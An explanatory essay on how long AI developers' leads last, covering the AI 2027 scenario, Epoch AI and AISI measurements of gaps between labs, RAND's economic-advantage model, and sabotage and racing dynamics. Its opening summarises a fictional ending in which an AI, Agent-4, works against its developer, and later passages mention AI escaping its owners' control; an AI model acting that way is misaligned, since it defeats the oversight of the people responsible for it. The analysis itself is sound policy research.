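*AI 2027* has a second ending, in which OpenBrain finds that Agent-4 is working against it and goes back to a weaker but more transparent system. The switch uses up its entire lead, and by December 2027 OpenBrain and DeepCent have equally capable AIs. The American government has meanwhile taken the other American companies' data centres and given them to OpenBrain, which now has five times as much computing power as DeepCent. Because AIs do all the research on both sides, the extra chips make OpenBrain faster. By February 2028 its multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is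 150, while American cyberattacks slow China's progress by 40 per cent.

A lead in chips is harder to lose than a lead in ideas. In the story, OpenBrain gives up its whole time lead and is ahead again within two months. This outcome assumes that AIs on both sides are about equally good at finding new methods, since in the real 2020s clever researchers sometimes made up for a shortage of chips.

A short lead may also be dangerous before anyone uses it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario for general readers, imagines America on course to reach superintelligence three months before China. If both governments believe that the first to arrive will win, China must either accept defeat or do something drastic, such as attack American data centres. He hopes the same fear might lead to a deal. In AI 2027 itself, the Pentagon plans attacks on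 Chinese data centres, Chinese hawks want to act against Taiwan, and American leaders ignore China's requests for a treaty because they think they are winning.

### Later corrections to its pace

The authors warned from the start that the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At five times slower, the last stretch to superintelligence would take 20 months instead of four, and a two-month lead would cover a tenth of it instead of half.

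The team has since moved its dates later. All its forecasters had treated 2027 as one of the most likely years for an AI that could replace the best programmers, but Eli Lifland's median estimate in April 2025 was already 2030. In July 2025 the team moved its forecasting model's median estimate a year and a half later. In November it added a note saying that 2027 had been its most likely year for AGI and that its median estimates were somewhat later. In December it replaced a graph of expected progress because it had drawn the original curve incorrectly.

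The story's early dates also depended on the length of the programming tasks AIs can complete. That length had doubled about every four months since 2024, and the scenario needed the doubling to get faster. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, so the trend had continued but not sped up. These corrections mostly concern when the fast period starts. If the takeoff is just as fast, a later start doesn't make a two-month lead matter less, but it gives rivals more time to buy chips and both sides more time to improve their security.

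## Measured gaps between leading AI developers, 2023 to 2026

The six-month gap in *AI 2027* came from a rough comparison of two real models. By 2026 several organisations were regularly measuring the gaps between real developers. The systems they measured fell short of AGI, so their figures can't show how long the first AGI project will be the only one. But they measured leads in AI, whereas earlier writers had to reason by analogy with bombs and rockets.

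### How long each company stayed ahead

Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. No later model led for as long as 100 days. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median one led for about seven weeks.

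That count makes the leads look shorter than they were, because a company often replaced its own model at the top. Four OpenAI models in a row held the top place between April and November 2025. In Epoch AI's scores to August 2026, the top place changed companies nine times between February 2024 and June 2026. OpenAI held it for about 86 per cent of the time between GPT-4's release and June 2026.

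The time another company took to match a model's score is a closer measure of lead time. The table gives this time for eight leading models, calculated from the same scores and release dates. Epoch AI treats scores within one point of each other as equal when it compares countries, and the last column applies that rule to companies.

| Model | Released | First rival to reach its score | Lead | Lead if a score within one point counts |
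|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 352 days | 352 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | o1-mini (OpenAI) | 84 days | 47 days |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 98 days | 69 days |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 216 days | 84 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 days | 103 days |
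| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 days | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 126 days | 56 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 47 days | 47 days |

The last column is more reliable. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came out 84 days after o3 and scored 0.15 points lower. Most of these scores are uncertain by two or three points in either direction, so a 0.15-point difference doesn't show which model is better, yet under the strict rule o3 keeps its lead for another four months. The order at the top is just as uncertain. GPT-5.5 Pro was in front when Epoch AI published its count of leading models, but in the scores to August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had been ahead of it since June by less than a point.

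No other company came within a point of GPT-4 for almost a year, so its lead does not depend on the rule. Since then, leads between the top companies have mostly lasted one to four months.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

Most leading American companies keep their best models closed, meaning customers can use them only through the companies' own services. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so how far these models lag behind the best closed ones shows roughly how long a capability stays with the few companies that can build it.

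Epoch AI estimated how far the best open-weight model lagged behind the leading model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It measured the lag from the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

The "not clearly better" standard favours the follower. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When it required the open model's score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The average difference in score was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points is nearly seven months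 of progress. Six months is probably the better estimate of the lag.

Epoch AI used a different rule to compare countries and found that the best Chinese model trailed the leading model by an average of seven months up to December 2025. Every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States. The gap ranged from four to 14 months and was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the seven-month average differs from the three-month figure for open-weight models mostly because the rules differ and because Meta, an American company, had some of the best open models in 2023 and 2024.

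An average also doesn't show how much the lag depends on when it is measured. The lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, and then drops suddenly. By the rule for countries, the best Chinese model was about seven months behind on 15 July 2026. The next day the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the lag fell to a little over four months.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, but only on cybersecurity tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes AISI's tests of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It concludes that they performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

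AISI tested V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, each needing a particular skill, and on long simulated attacks on a whole network, which it calls ranges. On the short tasks V4-Pro was five months behind. On one range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at such work even when released, so V4-Pro's lag there was longer than seven months. AISI gave the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them.

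GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, has been measured the most. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different general index, from the company Artificial Analysis, and matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Nearest earlier American model | Lag |
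|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| American government assessment | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Gemini 3 Pro | 7 months |

The same model is between three and seven months behind, depending on the test. AISI also warns that the cyber lags do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

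Followers may be further behind than public tests suggest. Developers can train their models to do well on tests whose questions are available, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. According to *How far behind are open models*, the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. The post adds that private tests may slightly exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies that may serve them badly. If the post's figure is right, Epoch AI's estimate of four months would be closer to eight.

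Once a follower catches up, the capability gets cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid about $6 a task for GLM-5.2 and about $15 for Claude Opus 4.6. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards. AISI therefore treats the lag as the time defenders have to prepare.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

"The Last Ones", one of AISI's cyber ranges, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. No model had finished it before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

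OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 had also finished the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in 6 of 10, and was the first model to finish AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10.

By public dates, Anthropic's lead on this test was 16 days. That is too short for OpenAI to have learned anything useful from the announcement, so it must have been building a model of about the same ability at the same time. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic had thought its model dangerous enough to justify a programme of more than $100 million to secure important software. About two weeks into that programme, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which could do as well on the range. OpenAI could watch how customers used GPT-5.5 and block those who misused it, which no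 one can do with an open-weight model.

Ten attempts are too few to show whether the newer Mythos Preview was really better than GPT-5.5 on "The Last Ones". A model that finishes 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, and for 6 in 10 the range is about 26 to 88 per cent. The result on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence that Anthropic was still ahead. It came from an updated version of a model that Anthropic had already announced, so a company can extend its lead without releasing a new model.

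Some people cited GPT-5.5's similar scores on other cyber tests as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated its lead. Similar scores show that the lead was short, but not that the jump in ability was small, since both companies could have made the same jump within weeks of each other.

### What a four-month lead means in capability

Researchers can convert a lead in time into a capability gap if they know how fast the tasks that models can do are getting longer. AISI and METR, a research non-profit, both measure a task's length by the time a human expert would need. AISI uses the length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. From METR's results on software tasks, AISI calculated that this length had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

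If the length doubles every four months, the leader's tasks are longer than the follower's by a factor of

2^(lead in months / 4)

| Lead | How many times longer the leader's tasks are |
|---|---|
| 7 weeks, the median time a model spent on top | 1.3 |
| 3 months, the shorter of Yudkowsky's two figures from 2021 | 1.7 |
| 4 months, Epoch AI's lag for open-weight models | 2 |
| 7 months, its average lag for Chinese models | 3.4 |
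| 24 months, the longer of Yudkowsky's two figures | 64 |

A four-month lead is one doubling in the length of cyber tasks a model can do. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do 16-minute tasks under its test conditions, so a developer four months behind on the same trend would have a model that could do 8-minute tasks. The factor of 64 for a two-year lead is the least reliable, because the trend had run for less than two years when AISI calculated it.

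The rate of progress is also uncertain. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. A four-month lead means tasks 1.4 times as long at the older rate and 1.8 times as long at the newer one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above either trend.

A model that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as powerful. Mythos Preview completed less than 40 per cent more steps of the range "The Last Ones" than Claude Opus 4.6, but it could finish the range and Opus 4.6 could not. When only the finished job counts, a small difference in ability can matter a great deal, though even a large difference may not matter if both models can finish.

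### How followers catch up

Reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem in many written steps before answering, show how fast a new method can spread between developers. OpenAI released the first one on 12 September 2024 without publishing how it was trained. By 24 February 2025, less than six months later, DeepSeek, Google, xAI and Anthropic had released their own. Rivals knew from OpenAI's release that the method worked and where to direct their effort, much as the Soviet government knew after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was possible. In January 2025 DeepSeek published both its method and the weights of its model R1, which other developers could then copy. R1 scored higher on Epoch AI's index than OpenAI's September models, but three points below its December model, o1.

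Researchers who change companies take unpublished knowledge with them. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and their company was the first to match GPT-4. In the summer of 2025 Meta, whose Llama 4 models had disappointed, set up a new laboratory and hired researchers from its rivals. By Epoch AI's scores, Llama 4 Maverick was nearly seven months behind the leading models at its release in April 2025. A year later Meta's new model, Muse Spark, was less than five months behind. Meta was also spending tens of billions of dollars a year, mostly on data centres, so the new researchers can't account for all of the improvement.

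A follower can also learn from the leader's product by sending the leader's model a very large number of questions and training its own model to answer in the same way, a method called distillation. This is cheap because the leader has already paid to find out how to produce good answers. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this.

A follower can distill only the models that a leader sells access to, not those it keeps to itself, and distillation alone is unlikely to carry the follower past the model it copies. Distillation may also leave gaps in the follower's abilities. The Decoder reports that in joint tests by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models on cyber tasks, though ahead of GLM-5.2. On Epoch AI's general index it was only a little over four months behind. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason for the cyber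 gap. American companies restrict what their models will do in cybersecurity, so a follower trained on their answers would see fewer good examples.

Theft is much harder to see in the figures. A stolen model would shorten a measured lag only if the thief released it or something built with it, which an intelligence agency would have no reason to do. In 2023, the weights of Meta's first Llama model appeared on the internet about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computers while he secretly worked for Chinese companies.

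Spending on computers can close a gap by itself, up to a point. xAI began work in 2023, and by July 2025 its Grok 4 model matched OpenAI's o3. Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI used more than seven times as much computation to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, but GPT-5 came out a month later and scored three points higher.

If a leader stopped publishing and stopped selling access to its models, rivals could no longer learn from its new papers or distill its models. They could still hire its staff, spy on it and buy more computers. MIRI had expected a careful project to stop both publishing and selling access, but all the companies in these measurements sold access to their models. The measured lags may therefore be shorter than the lead of a secretive project would be.

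### What release dates and test scores leave out

All these lags run from one release to another, but a developer may finish a model long before it releases it. The lead in development is

time between the releases + the leader's delay before release − the follower's delay before release

Release dates can understate a developer's lead. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. If Anthropic held Claude 3 Opus back for three months, OpenAI's lead was nearly 16 months measured from the end of training, compared with 12 months between releases. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, after further work. Grok 4 came 201 days after the announcement and 84 days after the release. Release dates can also overstate a lead, if the follower waits longer than the leader to release its model.

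Epoch AI notes that companies may hold back their best models for safety, for business reasons or to keep them from competitors. It lists an early version of Mythos Preview but gives it no score, so its ranking omits one of the most important models of 2026. It leaves out entirely any projects that release nothing, including any that governments run in secret.

Tests also can't show a gap between two models that both get full marks, even if one is more capable. AISI has only six cyber tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed a limit on how much text the model could process.

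People were still directing the research at all of these companies, and faster progress would change how large a capability gap a given lead produces. If task length began to double every two months and the leader stayed four months ahead, its models could complete tasks four times as long as the follower's could, instead of twice as long. If the lead shrank to two months, as Kokotajlo's correction implies it would when both companies progress at the faster rate, the tasks would still be only twice as long.

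## RAND's model of when a temporary lead becomes lasting

Since 2023, leads between AI developers have mostly lasted a few months, and so far another company has always caught up. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, RAND economist Sytsma (2026) asked when followers would stop catching up. He modelled competition over AGI between two economies, a leader and a follower. He says the leader has a decisive economic advantage if its early lead keeps increasing its own growth, so that the income gap widens and the follower can do nothing in time to close it.

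### What the model tracks

The model follows how far the leader is ahead in four things:

- **Technology quality**, or how productive its AI is when someone uses it
- **Deployment**, or how much of the economy's work AI does
- **Hardware**, meaning the chips, data centres and power that run the AI
- **Capital**, meaning all other machines and buildings, which need separate tracking only when investment is slow.

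Sytsma assumes that AGI can do any job a person can, so adding AI raises output in the same way as adding workers. He measures each gap as a natural logarithm, so a gap of 0.25 means the leader is 28 per cent ahead, and a gap of 0.69 means it is twice as good.

Let *Q*, *D* and *H* be the gaps in quality, deployment and hardware, and let *Y* be the income gap. The leader starts with a push from outside the model, such as better laboratories or looser regulation, which lasts between three months and two years. After that, the gaps change each year as follows:

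change in *Q* = *q* × *Q* + *β* × (the smaller of *D* and *H*)

change in *D* = *ρ* × *Q* + *d* × *D* − *τ* × (*D* − *H*)

change in *H* = *μ* × *Y* + *h* × *H*

The last part of the second line applies only when *D* is larger than *H*. Better technology makes AI worth using in more places, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the technology. The extra income pays for hardware, which lets the leader run more AI. If the leader wants to use more AI than it has hardware for, the shortage slows deployment, and the leader learns only from the AI it can run.

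| Symbol | Meaning | Range Sytsma tried |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | How the quality gap changes by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| *d* | How the deployment gap changes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| *h* | How the hardware gap changes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| *β* | How much deployment improves quality | 0 to 1 |
| *ρ* | How much quality increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| *μ* | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
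| *τ* | How strongly a hardware shortage slows deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

A negative *q*, *d* or *h* means the follower catches up through copying, trade or its own investment. At −0.14, a gap halves in about five years. Sytsma based the range for *d* on how quickly people took up smartphones, and the range for *h* on how long chip factories and data centres take to build. He had no precedent for *β* and *ρ*, so he tested values from no effect to a very strong one.

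Income also depends on capital. If investors respond quickly, the income gap equals *Q* + *D*, or *Q* + *H* when hardware is short. If they respond slowly, only 70 per cent of that gap appears at first, and the rest follows as the leader builds new factories and offices.

### When the follower catches up

Suppose that both sides have plenty of hardware. Once the initial push has ended, the follower catches up if both of these hold:

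*q* + *d* < 0

*q* × *d* > *β* × *ρ*

The second condition compares the forces that close the gaps with the loop between deployment and quality, which Sytsma calls a flywheel. If *q* and *d* are both −0.2, their product is 0.04, so the gap closes only if *β* × *ρ* is below 0.04, for example if each is below 0.2. If *β* × *ρ* is above 0.04, the leader pulls away even though its technology leaks to the follower.

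When hardware is short, a different loop matters, because the leader can widen the deployment gap only by buying hardware. The conditions become:

*q* + *h* + *μ* < 0

*q* × (*h* + *μ*) > *β* × *μ*

A shortage of hardware usually makes it easier for the follower to catch up. But if the leader spends enough of its extra income on hardware, the shortage starts to protect its lead, because the poorer follower can't afford to match that spending.

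When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the income gap but doesn't change whether a lead grows.

If *q* is positive, better AI speeds up its own improvement, as in an intelligence explosion. If hardware is also plentiful, the second condition always fails because *d* is always negative, and the leader gets further ahead even if it learns nothing from deployment.

### A run by hand

In one of Sytsma's imagined futures, which he calls the development flywheel, *q*, *d* and *h* are all −0.2, *β* and *ρ* are 0.9, and *μ* is 0.1. The technology leaks quickly, but the leader learns a great deal from deployment. The leader gets a push of 0.5 a year in each gap for six months, so it starts about 0.25 ahead in each. The following calculation moves forward one year at a time and assumes that investors respond quickly.

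Deployment immediately outgrows hardware, so the hardware limit applies and the income gap is *Q* + *H* = 0.5, which makes the leader about 1.65 times as rich as the follower.

1. In the first year, the quality gap loses 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 to copying and gains 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 from deployment, which brings it to 0.425.
2. The hardware gap loses 0.05 and gains 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 from the extra income, so it stays at 0.25.
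3. The income gap is now 0.675, and the leader is 1.96 times as rich.
4. In the second year, the quality gap rises to 0.565 and the hardware gap to about 0.27, because the leader has more income to spend.

The table continues this run and compares it with two of Sytsma's other futures. In the "scaling wall", gaps close quickly and deployment produces very little learning. In the "stable gap", both effects are moderate.

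| Year | Scaling wall | Stable gap | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 1.48 | 1.65 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 1.64 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.62 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 1.04 | 1.55 | 16 |
| 14 | 1.02 | 1.50 | 137 |

The three leaders start with the same advantage. Within fourteen years, one has lost almost all of it and another is 137 times as rich as its rival. The third keeps a stable gap only because hardware is scarce. Its *β* × *ρ* (0.08) is greater than its *q* × *d* (0.0225), so it would pull away too if hardware were plentiful.

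In this model, a longer initial push brings the result sooner, but it can't turn a lead that would fade into one that grows. If the flywheel leader had its push for three months instead of six, it would start with half the gap and take nearly five years longer to become 100 times as rich.

The gap also becomes absurdly large, with the flywheel leader more than 100,000 times as rich as the follower by year 20. Sytsma acknowledges that if followers tried harder as they fell further behind, the gap would probably level off, though at a very large size. The calculation is therefore more useful for predicting whether a gap will widen or narrow than how large it will become.

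### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from his ranges, each run covering 20 simulated years. He counted how often the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower. At that point, a leader that spends a tenth of its income on hardware is spending ten times the follower's entire annual output.

| Length of the initial push | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
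|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The follower eventually catches up in about a fifth of the runs, however long the push lasts. In the remaining runs the gap grows but doesn't reach 100-fold within 20 years, and by then the leader is only about 30 per cent richer on average.

These shares are not probabilities. Sytsma drew *q* evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs, or roughly 2,500. Of those, 1,942 reached a 100-fold gap, which is nearly four in five. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did, about one in eighteen. The finding that around half of all leads become overwhelming therefore mostly reflects how often the simulation included an intelligence explosion. Someone who doubts that AI can speed up its own improvement should expect a share much closer to one in eighteen.

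Sytsma's upper limit for *q* is also shaky. He started from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year. He then supposed that automated research makes this four times faster, that half of it improves quality, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the gain:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

This is how much the quality gap would grow each year. But the model multiplies *q* by the gap, *Q*, so the two figures agree only when *Q* is 1, meaning the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. The model gives less growth than he calculated for a smaller lead and more for a larger one.

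He also tested what would happen if the follower acted once the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and makes it harder for the leader to turn income into hardware. Under "ecosystem containment", it persuades other countries not to use the leader's AI. At medium strength, denial prevented a 100-fold gap in 68 per cent of the runs without an intelligence explosion but only 6 per cent of those with one. Containment prevented it in 15 per cent and under 1 per cent respectively.

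The flywheel example shows why. Medium denial lowers *β* to 0.72, *μ* to 0.08, *q* to −0.24 and *h* to −0.22. The income gap (in logarithms) still grows, but by about 5.5 per cent a year instead of about 15. With an intelligence explosion, the same policy lowers *q* by 0.04, which makes little difference if *q* is 0.3.

A follower with a fifth of the leader's income would probably struggle to impose such restrictions. The obvious real example is American control of chip sales to China, which the United States imposed while it was ahead. In the simulations, restrictions work better when they are imposed earlier, and a follower would also have more means to impose them while it was still nearly level. But it would have to act before it knew which kind of lead it faced. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma's short summary of his report, gives a median of about ten years to a 100-fold gap with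 an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one. A few of the runs with an explosion take only three years.

### Whether a richer leader could dominate

Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage means having enough power to dominate the world. Sytsma's economic advantage means having a widening economic lead, so a leader that is 30 per cent richer and slowly pulling away has it, though it could not dominate anyone. Sytsma doesn't claim that a rich leader could force others to obey, and he leaves open how income would turn into military power. He also leaves out alliances, third countries and AI that escapes its owners' control.

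Writers who discuss military power disagree about how large a lead would be enough. The answer depends on how fast the leader's AI improves, how well the leader keeps its secrets, how long it takes to build weapons, how the rival could respond, and whether the leader would use its advantage.

**Speed of growth.** Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to give a "decisive economic and military advantage". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes him as a leading supporter of the race it opposes. Supporters expect automated research to turn a small lead into a large one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) imagines 10,000 copies of an AI that does excellent AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if research as a whole became only ten times faster, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years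 of progress at today's pace.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no single step in capability is likely to be decisive. If AI advanced through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. IAPS agrees that the size of the gap is what matters, and that reaching superintelligence a week earlier would not automatically bring supremacy. The disagreement is over whether automated research would put the leader fifteen levels ahead before the follower had automated its own research.

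Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that very rapid progress makes people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country has the advantage. This is a good reason not to want an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't make the follower any safer.

**Secrecy.** A rival that steals the leader's model closes the gap in quality at once. One widely used scale has five levels of security, and only the top level protects against the best-resourced governments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three and doubt the companies could reach four or five within a few months. But theft wouldn't remove the whole lead, because the gaps in deployment and hardware would remain. Sytsma likewise argues that DeepSeek's cheap and capable model narrowed the gap in technology but not in infrastructure.

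In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had weapons perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost about 300 people, while Iraq lost tens of thousands. People who expect a short AI lead to be decisive argue that superintelligence could compress decades of military research into a few years, giving the leader a similar advantage. A lead of that size is close to the 30-year standard Kokotajlo used.

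But the coalition had already built its aircraft and guided bombs in large numbers, while the leader in AI would still have to manufacture whatever its system designed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones, and progress in robotics has been too slow for factories to produce them quickly. Robots that build more robots would shorten the delay, but someone would still have to build the first ones. Cyberattacks don't need factories, so they are the most plausible way for a lead of only a few months to matter.

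Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War is weak evidence about a contest between the United States and China. Hendrycks and colleagues separate two kinds of military advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could, for example, destroy a rival's power grid with a cyberattack, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear missiles. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could prevent that retaliation too, perhaps by finding every submarine and mobile launcher or by building defences that stop the missiles.

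A strategic monopoly requires an almost perfect ability to disable a rival's nuclear weapons. Disabling 95 per cent of a thousand warheads would leave fifty, enough to destroy many of the attacker's cities. IAPS notes that a country can keep its nuclear command systems disconnected from other networks. It also thinks that swarms of tiny drones sent to jam missile launchers would probably miss some. A short lead might therefore bring subnuclear dominance, but a monopoly would take much longer, since the leader would have to develop, build and test the necessary weapons without the rival noticing.

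**Willingness.** A leader might be able to defeat its rival and still decide that doing so wasn't worth it, as the United States did with its atomic monopoly. IAPS calls an advantage "overwhelming" only if the leader could use it with almost no losses. Using an advantage that is only decisive might still mean losing a few cities or a great deal of trade. The rival can't count on the leader's restraint, because nothing holds the leader to an earlier promise once it can ignore outside pressure. One suggestion is to train the leader's AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a replacement that would help, though few governments would accept that limit.

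### What the doubt does to the race

Doubts about a decisive advantage also change how much a country gains by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express this with the payoffs to one country, shown in the table. Only the order of the payoffs matters.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Race, if winning probably brings dominance | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if winning probably doesn't | 3 | 1 |
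| Hold back | 3 | 0 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy once its top payoff falls from 4 to 3. In this table, however, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Their case therefore depends on the claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. They argue for this at length, and one of their reasons is that China does not seem to be racing to AGI. If they are right, the two countries' choices are not independent, and the table leaves out the main reason to hold back.

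### How rivals could shorten the lead

The follower in Sytsma's model can restrict and invest, but it never attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that in reality, any country making an open bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, whether they fear what it would do with superintelligence or fear that it would lose control of it. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A rival could secretly corrupt a training run, attack a data centre's computers, or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.

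Their precedent is from the early 1960s, when the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The case shows that governments consider preventive attacks, but also that they sometimes decide against them.

The analysis by IAPS tries to estimate how likely such attacks are to slow AI development, taking the United States as the leader and China as its rival. Its author, Oscar Delaney, gives his own probabilities for three claims:

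- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence: about 70 per cent.
- If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months: about 60 per cent.
- If it does, the United States will back down instead of risking a world war: about 60 per cent.

Multiplying them gives about 25 per cent. These are one researcher's judgements, but the six-month figure is useful for comparison. Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models were on average about seven months behind, so a six-month delay would remove almost all of that lead if China kept working at its usual speed. If both countries agreed to slow down, the lead might survive, but it would matter less.

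If a takeoff lasted months or years, a rival could probably see it coming and act. If it lasted days, the rival might notice too late, and if it lasted decades, the rival could follow and would have no reason to attack. Delaney also points out that a rival would have no clear moment to strike, because a leader could add computers a few at a time so that no single step seemed worth a war. But a rival can make its limits known gradually, starting with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage before it considers missiles.

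The leader could protect itself by moving its computers underground or spreading training across many sites, but this would take time and money, and the delay might let the rival catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if better security stopped cyberattacks and secret sabotage from working, missiles would be the only threat left. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous system there, and such a mistake between nuclear powers could start a nuclear war.

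Sabotage would probably only delay a dangerous project, because bombing a data centre doesn't stop methods and chips from improving elsewhere. Eventually such a project could be small enough to hide.

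## Plans that spend a lead on safety work, and Anthropic's 2026 pause condition

A leading AI project that tries to dominate its rivals invites sabotage. It could instead slow down and use its lead to make its AI safe, as MIRI hoped a careful project would. Its rivals get a month closer for each month it spends this way, so how much safety work it can do depends on who they are and what they would risk to get ahead.

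### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much care competing teams would take if each wanted to build the first AI. In their model, chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and

score = capability − safety

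The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.6 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, while the other has a capability of 0.4 and chooses a safety level of 0.2. Subtracting safety from capability gives scores of 0.1 and 0.2, so the weaker team wins, and its AI has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

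Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own.

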